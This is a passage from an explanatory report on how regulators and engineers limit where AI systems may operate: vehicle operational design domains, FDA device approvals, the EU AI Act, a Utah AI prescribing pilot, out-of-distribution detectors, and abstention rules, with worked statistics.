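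The value of such an approval depends on the scrutiny behind it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In its response to the same consultation, the Alliance said that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical capacity to review safety cases before deployment, and that no country can yet assess them in the depth envisaged in the draft. It prefers audits of the manufacturers' documents, and wants "independent" reviewers to include a manufacturer's own staff if they are organisationally separate. If the Alliance is right about capacity, its argument supports Consumer Reports' concern, at least for the first few years. Both organisations agree that nobody has yet defined how to measure a competent and careful driver.

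After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them, with prompt notice of the most serious ones. A report can show whether the limits work only if it states whether the vehicle was inside its ODD at the time. Consumer Reports wants any US version of these requirements to include at least that information. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) points out that companies reporting crashes to NHTSA can currently have the ODD status withheld from the public as confidential business information. When it is withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether a car crashed in conditions its manufacturer had promised it could handle.

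The rules also have to cover systems that move to new places. Suppose a manufacturer has shown that its car drives safely on French motorways. German motorways may meet every condition in the car's ODD but have different traffic laws. Under guidance proposed in summer 2026, the ODD might need no change, but the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case before operating under traffic laws it had not shown the car could comply with (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Even then, the car may need further permission, because the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles leave member states free to regulate how these vehicles operate on their roads. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) analyses such mismatches between vehicle approval and other regulations, and gives the ODD a central role in resolving them.

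### Medical devices: intended use, indications and off-label use

Medical device regulators have had much longer to define what an approval permits. In the United States, a device's intended use is its general purpose, which the FDA infers from the "objective intent" of those responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent includes advertisements, salespeople's statements and the device's design. A company therefore cannot limit a device's intended use by stating a narrow purpose on the label while advertising a broader one.

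The indications for use are narrower. They specify the disease or condition and the patients the device is meant for. The indications for IDx-DR cover the detection of more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They also specify the camera model, which is an engineering condition that would belong in an ODD. By including it, the FDA made part of the specification a condition of the permission.

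These limits follow the evidence closely. The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in which the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. A clinic that used the software with a different camera would have no such figures.

Indications restrict the manufacturer much more than the doctor. A manufacturer generally may not promote a device for an unapproved use, but US law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device to treat a patient for another condition. This off-label use is an ordinary part of medicine. Without it, children and people with rare diseases would have few treatments, since companies seldom pay for trials in small groups of patients.

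The law leaves this decision to doctors because they have training, can examine the patient and are accountable for the result. It is less clear that their training helps with a learned model. A cardiologist who prescribes a drug off-label can often reason from how the drug works, but a doctor who tries an image classifier on a new group of patients has little to reason from. The classifier's output looks the same whether or not it can handle the input. The lane detectors that failed in heavy snow show how far performance can drop outside the tested conditions.

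Learned models raise another difficulty, because a manufacturer may want to retrain them after approval. Normally a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the FDA. Since a 2022 amendment to US law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance asks for three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
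2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the new version has to achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they interact.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking the agency again, as long as it follows the protocol. The device must keep its intended use, and any change outside the plan is subject to the FDA's usual process.

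Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system plans to support a second camera. The maker's protocol might require the new version to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes in photographs from that camera. If the new version detects 174 out of 200, or 87%, it passes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 82% to 91%, so the true rate could well be below the target. A careful maker would apply the threshold to the lower end of the interval, or require more photographs.

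The American medical plan lets a permission expand, but only in ways the regulator has already examined. Vehicle regulators have begun to discuss a looser arrangement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to a UN group that authorities should regulate a carmaker's process for managing AI, which would avoid re-approving each model update. The regulator would mostly see the company's procedure for making changes, whereas under the American plan it sees the list of changes in advance.

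### The EU AI Act: when the user changes the purpose

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies the idea of an intended purpose to AI in general, although most of the Act does not cover vehicles under EU type-approval law. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Its sales materials help determine the intended purpose along with its instructions, as with medical devices in the US.

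Because the definition covers both a purpose and conditions, it can include much of what an engineer would put in an ODD. A provider of software that screens job applications might state that the software is for applications in English, for office jobs in Ireland, with a recruiter making the final decision. The language is a design limit and the recruiter's role is a limit on permitted use, but the Act puts both under one heading.

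The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as systems used in recruitment, education or access to essential services. Their providers have to assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. ISO 21448 also requires engineers to consider foreseeable misuse. If recruiters are likely to reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications, the provider cannot address that risk merely by forbidding the practice in the manual.

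A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an employer that buys the screening software. If the system is high-risk, the deployer must:

- use it according to the instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
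- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

The duty about input data is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a system be kept inside its operational design domain. The provider sets the limit, but the employer is the one who can see when applications fall outside it, for example because half of them are in Polish.

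A deployer can also change a system's purpose. If an employer uses a general chatbot, sold for drafting and summarising, to rank job applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes its provider and takes on all the duties of that role, including the risk assessment, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The original provider must cooperate and supply information unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause in a usage policy may be enough to specify this.

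Under the AI Act, whoever extends a system's permitted use becomes responsible for justifying the new use, whereas a doctor who uses a device off-label does not become its manufacturer. When an employer extends a chatbot's use, this rule seems right in principle, since the employer chose the use and the chatbot company may not know about it. But the employer has no access to the training data and may struggle to produce a convincing risk assessment. An honest employer may therefore give up the idea, and a careless one may never notice that it has become a provider.

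The arrangement also gives providers a reason to describe their products narrowly. A company can sell a capable model as a writing assistant, exclude every high-risk purpose in its terms, and leave customers to break those terms. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, which limits this tactic. The requirement to assess foreseeable misuse limits it less, because that requirement applies only to high-risk systems.

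Many of these duties do not yet apply if the EU adopted the delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The original Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those that form part of products already under EU safety law. The Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has entered into force, according to a headline published alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Legislators may have changed the proposed dates before passing the law, so an organisation that needs the exact date for its system should check the amended Act.

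### A permission that loosens in stages: the Utah pilot

Most of the approvals described so far take effect in full on one day, but Utah has tried a more gradual method. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

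The permission has two parts. One is a closed list: the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, meaning creams and gels that go on the skin. The other is a schedule of review by a physician:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions after the fact |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample |

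The list mainly limits how bad a mistake can be. Isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, cannot be on a list of topical treatments, so the system cannot prescribe it however badly it misjudges a case. This limit matters most after the 100th patient, when a patient may already be using a cream by the time the physician reviews the decision. The list protects much less against misdiagnosis. If the spots are not acne, every treatment on the list may be wrong, and the patient may put off seeing a doctor.

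The schedule limits how often mistakes can happen unnoticed, and simple statistics show how much evidence each stage can supply. Suppose the physician finds no harmful prescription among the first *n* patients. The highest rate of harmful prescriptions that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 patients *p* is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. So a perfect record over 500 patients is still compatible with about 60 harmful prescriptions among the next 10,000. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the physician notices every harmful decision, including those whose effects appear weeks later.

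Weekly sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If one prescription in 200 is harmful and the physician checks 20 a week (both figures are invented), the sample will include a harmful one only about one week in ten. Sampling is better at catching a large change, such as an update that makes the system much worse.

This amount of checking may be reasonable for creams and gels. The same thresholds would be hard to defend for drugs that can kill, because the acceptable rate of harm would be far lower and 500 patients would be too few to show that it had been met. The number of patients alone is also a poor basis for loosening review. A safer schedule would loosen review only if the error rate so far was below a stated limit, and would tighten it again if the rate rose.

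Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That list is much longer, but renewal is an easier decision because a doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient. "Prescribing" covers both choosing a drug and renewing it, which need quite different evidence, so a useful approved-use statement has to specify the decision as well as the subject.

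### Declared and enforced limits

Nolla Health's system can prescribe only the drugs on its list. This is an enforced limit, because the system itself prevents the excluded use. A declared limit appears only in a manual, a contract or a law, and depends on people to follow it. The choice between enforced and declared limits has been debated longest in driver assistance.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2017 that the car had allowed him to use Autopilot in ways that conflicted with Tesla's guidance and warnings. Autopilot was not designed for roads with crossing traffic, but drivers could still switch it on there.

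The NTSB recommended that six manufacturers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions for which they designed them. Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo replied that they were working on these safeguards. Tesla gave no formal response for years, but its staff told investigators that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under another crossing lorry, and its driver also died. This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions as a contributing cause.

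The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA can require a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot's safeguards against misuse. The software update added alerts, as well as extra checks when drivers used the steering feature off controlled-access highways, but it did not block the feature there. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. That month, Senator Markey's office (2024) wrote to the agency that many cars did nothing to stop drivers from turning on partial automation outside its ODD.

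Manufacturers can design a system so that it won't operate outside its approved limits. For example, General Motors designed Super Cruise, a Level 2 system it launched in 2017, to work only on roads the company had mapped in advance.

The new UN rules exclude driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. An earlier regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers it in countries that apply UN approvals. It defines "system boundaries" as the verifiable or measurable conditions within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist. When the system determines that it is outside them, it goes into an inactive mode and cannot start assisting. The manufacturer still chooses the boundaries, and the driver remains responsible throughout. The United States does not apply this regulation. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July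 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary describes it as guidance on automated driving systems, which do not include Level 2.

There is a serious case for letting users judge when to use a system. A driver using a Level 2 system has to watch the road anyway, and can see things that no map contains, such as a motorway exit that the police have closed. A lockout that switches the system off at every suspected boundary crossing may force the driver to take over suddenly, perhaps on a bend. If the map is out of date, it may also disable the system on a road where it would work well. A tired driver on a straight country road outside the ODD might be safer with lane-keeping than without it, just as a patient with a rare disease might be better off with an off-label treatment.

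But drivers are in a worse position than doctors to make this decision. Few of them have read the ODD, and none has had years of training in how the system fails. Experience can mislead them too. UNECE warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may supervise it less closely. A driver who has used Autopilot on a hundred ordinary roads without trouble has learned very little about how it will respond when a lorry crosses its path. The people in the lorry have not agreed to the risk either, whereas a patient can refuse an off-label treatment.

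The case for lockout is stronger for limits that a car can check reliably. A car with a good map and satellite positioning can usually identify the type of road it is on, so there is little reason to leave that judgement to the driver. The risk of a sudden handover is a reason to make handovers gradual, but it does not arise if the system never starts. Lockout is less convenient for drivers, but Super Cruise's buyers evidently accepted that.

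Other limits are harder to enforce. A car can use its map to prevent lane-keeping from starting on a country road, but to do the same when snow hides the lines, it must first detect that its camera image has become unreliable. UNECE acknowledges that an assistance system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, which is one reason the regulation keeps the driver in charge.

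## Detecting inputs outside the operating conditions

A car that must not use lane-keeping in snow has to detect snow. It also helps if the car can detect that its lane detector is failing. This is a different task because the detector can work outside the car's operational design domain (ODD) and fail inside it.

### Regions of the world

Hodge and colleagues divide everything a system could encounter into regions, using their European traffic-sign detector as an example. W is the whole world, C is the ODD, M is the part of the ODD that the model covers, and B is the set of gaps inside M.

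| Region | Example | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese sign | The developers never meant the system to read it |
| In C, outside M | A rare European sign found in a few training images | Too little data |
| In B | A European sign that the model failed to learn | The training process |
| In M, outside B | A common European sign that the model learned | None |

Gaps of type B are easy to overlook. If a sign appears in one of every thousand test images, a model that always misreads it loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Developers who tune training for the best overall score may never notice the error.

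Real regions need not be nested like these. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 training images for a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. Only 64% were inside the ODD, which limits the aircraft's position and angle on approach. For a model trained on the full set, the other 36% would be in distribution but outside the ODD. The rare European sign is the reverse case, inside the ODD but out of distribution. Engineers therefore need one detector to compare the conditions with the written limits and another to compare the input with the training data.

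Neither detector establishes whether the model's answer is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. An ideal monitor would reject every input outside this scope and accept all others. For a yes-or-no question, building such a monitor would be as hard as building a perfect model, because reversing the model's answer whenever the monitor raised an alarm would make every answer correct. Real monitors can only detect signs that an error is likely.

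### Distribution shift

The inputs a system receives in service can differ from its training data in several ways. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of each label y for a given input x, stays the same. This happens when a model trained on daytime images is used at night, or when a camera starts producing blurred images. In a label shift, p(y) changes, for example because a new kind of sign appears on the roads. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change, as when a government gives an existing sign a new meaning. A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect a concept shift.

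Some shifts are too slow to show up in any single input, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot, an example from Hodge and colleagues. A monitor can look for such shifts by comparing a large batch of recent inputs with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose 20% of the training images fall below some brightness, but 45% of this month's images do. The gap is then at least 0.25. With a thousand independent images in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 0.06.

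### Monitors for stated conditions

The most direct way to enforce an ODD is to measure each condition and compare it with its limit. A car can detect rain with a rain sensor, identify the type of road from satellite positioning and a map, and check that its sensors work by running self-tests. Dario and colleagues point out that most such monitors follow explicit rules, which makes it possible to verify and certify them.

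These monitors cannot detect conditions that nobody listed or that the car cannot measure. They also miss problems that affect the model's input but not the measurements. Dario and colleagues showed this by adding noise to their runway images while leaving the aircraft's recorded position and angle unchanged. The strongest noise raised the share of images the model got wrong from 20% to 82%, but it would not have changed the results of a monitor that checked only position and angle.

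Visibility is particularly hard to monitor in a car that has only cameras, because the software has to assess the cameras' view using only their own images. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect degraded camera performance. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one fatal, involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

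The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, so even a correct alert can come too late.

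General-purpose models that take images and text might substitute for missing sensors. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) tested four of them on 2,320 images of 232 road features and conditions, such as worn markings and types of precipitation. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the main feature or condition in 73% of the images, though newer models may do better. The team considers 73% too low for use on board a car but good enough to help people audit a route in advance.

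On a second dataset, with fewer and more familiar categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were false. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were false. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o here because a false detection could make a car stop or disengage needlessly in dense traffic, which is dangerous.

### Learned detectors

A learned detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it appears. Most of these detectors use quantities that the model already computes. A classifier produces a number z_k, called a logit, for each label k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

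p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax score is the largest probability in a classifier's softmax output, and the detector raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. With three possible signs, an image with logits of 6, 2 and 1 has a score of 0.98, while an image with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 has a score of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would accept the first image and raise an alarm for the second.

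The energy score uses the denominator of the softmax function:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy also depends on their size. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the same softmax score as logits of 1, −3 and −4, because each logit in the second set is 5 lower. Their energies are −6.0 and −1.0, so an energy detector can distinguish them.

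Another approach uses the model's features, the list of numbers e(x) from the layer just before the logits. The developer computes the average features μ_c for each class c in the training data, along with the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The detector then measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest class:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

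The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the training data to give more weight to deviations in directions where the data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first feature and 100 in the second.

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. If they disagree about an input, the training data may not have settled how to treat it. One measure of disagreement is

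I = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. If two models each give 50% to "stop" and 50% to "give way", I is 0, because they agree that the sign is ambiguous. If one gives 100% to "stop" and the other 100% to "give way", their average is also 50:50, but I is log 2, or about 0.69.

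### True alarms, false alarms and rare events

The true-positive rate is the share of outside inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of inside inputs that do. Lowering the unfamiliarity score needed to trigger an alarm raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen outside input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen inside input, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

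Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to write requirements in terms of both error rates instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Even good rates can give poor results when outside inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside, and a detector catches 95% of outside inputs with a false-positive rate of 5%. Among a million inputs:

| | Outside inputs | Inside inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 49,995 |
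| No alarm | 5 | 949,905 |

There are about 500 false alarms for every true one. At ten images a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare outside inputs are. If the scores of inside and outside inputs follow normal curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that recognise their own uncertainty, describes the area under the precision–recall curve as particularly informative when outside inputs are rare. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is 0.19% in this example.

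### Averaging over time and combining monitors

A system can reduce false alarms by acting only after three consecutive alarms. The false-positive rate then falls from 5% to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the detection rate falls from 95% to 0.95³, or 86%. If one in 10,000 runs of three images is outside the operating conditions, there are about 1.5 false alarms for each true one.

This calculation assumes that, when the car is inside its limits, a false alarm on one image does not make another more likely on the next. That is far from true of consecutive camera images, since an odd shadow that causes a false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the false-positive rate for three in a row is 3.2%. With the same detection rate, there are then about 370 false alarms for each true one, which is hardly better than before.

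More refined statistics can depend on the same assumption. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that combines results from a sliding window of data using Fisher's method. This method takes the p-value from each of k tests, meaning the probability of a result at least that unusual for an inside input, and computes

X = −2 Σ log pᵢ

If the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Four p-values of 0.1 give X = 18.4 and a combined p-value of about 0.018, so four mildly unusual images together are strong evidence. If the images are nearly identical views of the same shadow, the evidence is only about as strong as a single p-value of 0.1.

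*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime were easy to detect. For changes in the simulated physics, the strongest detector traded detection performance against delay in raising the alarm.

Another option is to combine different monitors. If two independent monitors each have the rates in the example, requiring both to raise an alarm leaves about 28 false alarms per true one but catches only 90% of outside inputs. Acting when either monitor raises an alarm catches 99.75% but nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Independence is again hard to achieve, because two monitors that use the same camera, or features from the same model, will often fail together.

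Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for runway detection. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD. The second checked simple properties of each image, such as brightness, against the training data. The third checked whether the model's internal values fell in the range they had taken for correct training answers. The team tested them on 2,212 simulated images of runways that were new to the model, which was wrong on about a fifth of them by a fairly strict standard. These percentages follow from the team's results:

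| Monitors | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, not much more than the roughly 41% that rejecting the same share of images (40.8%) at random would have caught. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance, while the image-property monitor performed at about chance level. Even with all three in use, more than one in six accepted answers was wrong.

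Among the corrupted images, the image-property monitor rejected all those with the strongest noise, while the monitor of internal values caught only 6% of the model's errors on them. In medium fog, however, the image-property monitor also rejected about four-fifths of the images the model got right. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too high for safety-critical use. They used a deliberately simple image-property monitor and a small model, so better designs may do better.

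### Why learned detectors miss inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such results have a deeper cause than poor tuning. A classifier learns features that distinguish its own classes from each other, and those features may be useless for recognising anything else. They trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

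Softmax and energy scores have a related problem, because they measure uncertainty about which label is right. Uncertainty can be high for an inside image that contains two labelled objects, and low for an unfamiliar object that shares the features of one class. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of inside images, and scores based on the logits also accepted more than 60% of outside images on average. When a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, similar detectors accepted over 95% of the examples from one outside dataset, which is no better than chance.

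The usual remedies help only in part:

- Combining feature and softmax scores improved some results but not others, and cannot help if inside and outside inputs have the same features.
- Training the model to be uncertain on examples of outside inputs usually improved detection, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
- Ensembles measure uncertainty about which model is right, and this shrinks as inside data accumulate, even though outside inputs still exist.
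- Larger models have better features, but even one trained on internet-scale data left more than 5% error that no detector using its features could remove.

Such a detector can still be useful, although these are serious objections to making it the only safeguard. The dog was a hard case because it resembles a cat, and many outside inputs are much easier to recognise. Missing an outside input is also not always dangerous. Hodge and colleagues note that a system may handle an unfamiliar input safely, although its safety case cannot guarantee that. They also warn against treating high accuracy as proof of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious hazards.

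### When detection is possible at all

Learning theory offers some explanation of why no detector works everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper that asked when a detector can learn its task from inside examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

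for every combination D of inside and outside distributions under consideration. Here S is a set of n inside examples, R_D is the expected loss, and inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier h can achieve. In other words, with enough data the algorithm must come close to the best possible detector, whichever outside inputs it later meets.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect inputs outside the operating conditions from inside examples alone is impossible without restrictions on the distributions, because inside and outside inputs may overlap. If a blurred image could come from either, the best decision about it depends on how often blurred images come from outside, and inside examples contain no information about that.

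Detection can be impossible even when inputs inside and outside the operating conditions do not overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, in this case, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many of them that the result gives little assurance in practice. The theory also supports detection when outside images differ clearly from inside ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect a universal detector and should design different detectors for different situations.

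*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It disproves a conjecture from the earlier work by showing that a lack of overlap is not enough, even under a looser standard that lets the amount of data needed vary between distributions. But detection becomes learnable under this standard if a minimum distance τ separates inside inputs from outside ones. The detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outside input, and it rejects fewer inside ones as the number of examples grows.

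That guarantee does not cover a typical ODD limit. If the limit for rain is 2.5 mm/h, 2.4 is inside and 2.6 is outside, with no gap between the two ranges. Garov and Chaudhuri prove other positive results that replace the gap with assumptions about how smoothly the data are distributed, but for rain, fitting a sensor is much simpler.

### Do the written conditions matter to the model?

A rain sensor is useful only if rain causes the model to fail. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid question whether people can choose the right conditions. People describe roads, weather and other road users, but a learned model processes arrays of numbers. Fog or rain may not be as hard for the model as it is for people, and the model may fail on things that no person would find difficult. Their example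 is an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus.

They argue that testing mainly against a human description can therefore create false confidence. Adding detail to the ODD, or more training data, would at best "plug a few more holes". They propose that engineers investigate the model itself to find out where it works and use the results to design monitors and other safeguards. Engineers would retrain only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and there was no better way to deal with it.

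The runway results support this argument. The model was wrong on 22% of the images outside the ODD and 20% of those inside it, so the limits on position and angle were almost no help in predicting where it would fail. The lane detectors that Gamerdinger and colleagues tested are a counterexample, because snow had a very large effect and is an obvious condition for a person to list. People can evidently identify some of the conditions that matter, but an ODD alone does not show which ones they missed.

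One possible answer is to keep the human description and add information from the model. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for the object detector of a car that parks itself:

1. Engineers start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and build a fault tree that traces the events that could cause it.
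2. They link those events to measurable conditions, including fog, light, rain and speed.
3. They build a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, which combines the conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data.
4. While the car operates, current measurements update the network, which estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

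An invented example shows the advantage of estimating the miss rate over using a fixed limit. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in dense fog, and the sensors indicate a 50% chance of dense fog. The estimated miss rate is 10.5%, which might justify slowing down before it was certain that the car had left its ODD.

This approach ties each condition to a hazard, so it is less arbitrary than a list drawn up from experience. But people still build the fault tree, so the network will omit any cause they don't think of. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation results to refine the limits automatically, but their published rules need checking. In the same range of light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if rain is below a certain level.

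*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) comes closer to Ryan and McDermid's proposal. It derives a human-readable ODD from the conditions in which an object detector performed reliably on a dataset, then uses the learned rules as a monitor while the car drives. The ODD therefore reflects the model's actual performance, but only in terms of recorded conditions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies the internal features that the model relies on to make its prediction. If those features are absent for a new image, a monitor discards the prediction, even if the image appears normal and the model's confidence score is high. This could catch errors that a weather sensor would miss, but the model can still give a wrong answer when all the right features are present.

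Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. One difficulty is translating a model's internal workings into terms a safety engineer can use. Another is that retraining can change where the model works, so engineers might have to repeat the investigation after each update. A written limit on rain keeps its meaning when the model changes, and a driver or regulator can understand it.

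## Abstention and what the system does instead of acting

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs an alternative to continuing as normal. One option is abstention, which means withholding an output or action because the system's confidence is too low or it is outside its limits. IDx-DR abstains by giving no diagnosis when a photograph is blurred. Abstaining prevents some errors, but it has drawbacks that depend on what happens next.

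### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for abstention in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention c. If the most likely answer has probability p_max, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_max, so the expected costs are

answering: 0 × p_max + 1 × (1 − p_max) = 1 − p_max

abstaining: c

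Abstaining is cheaper if c < 1 − p_max, which rearranges to

abstain if p_max < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two classes and c = 0.2, where c is the penalty for abstaining relative to a wrong answer. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. It does not need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is above 0.5, a two-class classifier never abstains, because its top answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

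The rule changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose that in eye screening the penalty is 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for an abstention (invented figures), and that p is the probability of disease. The average penalty is 10p for answering "healthy" and 1 − p for answering "diseased". Abstention has the lowest average penalty when p is between 0.05 and 0.5, so the system should abstain on a patient who is 90% likely to be healthy (p = 0.1).

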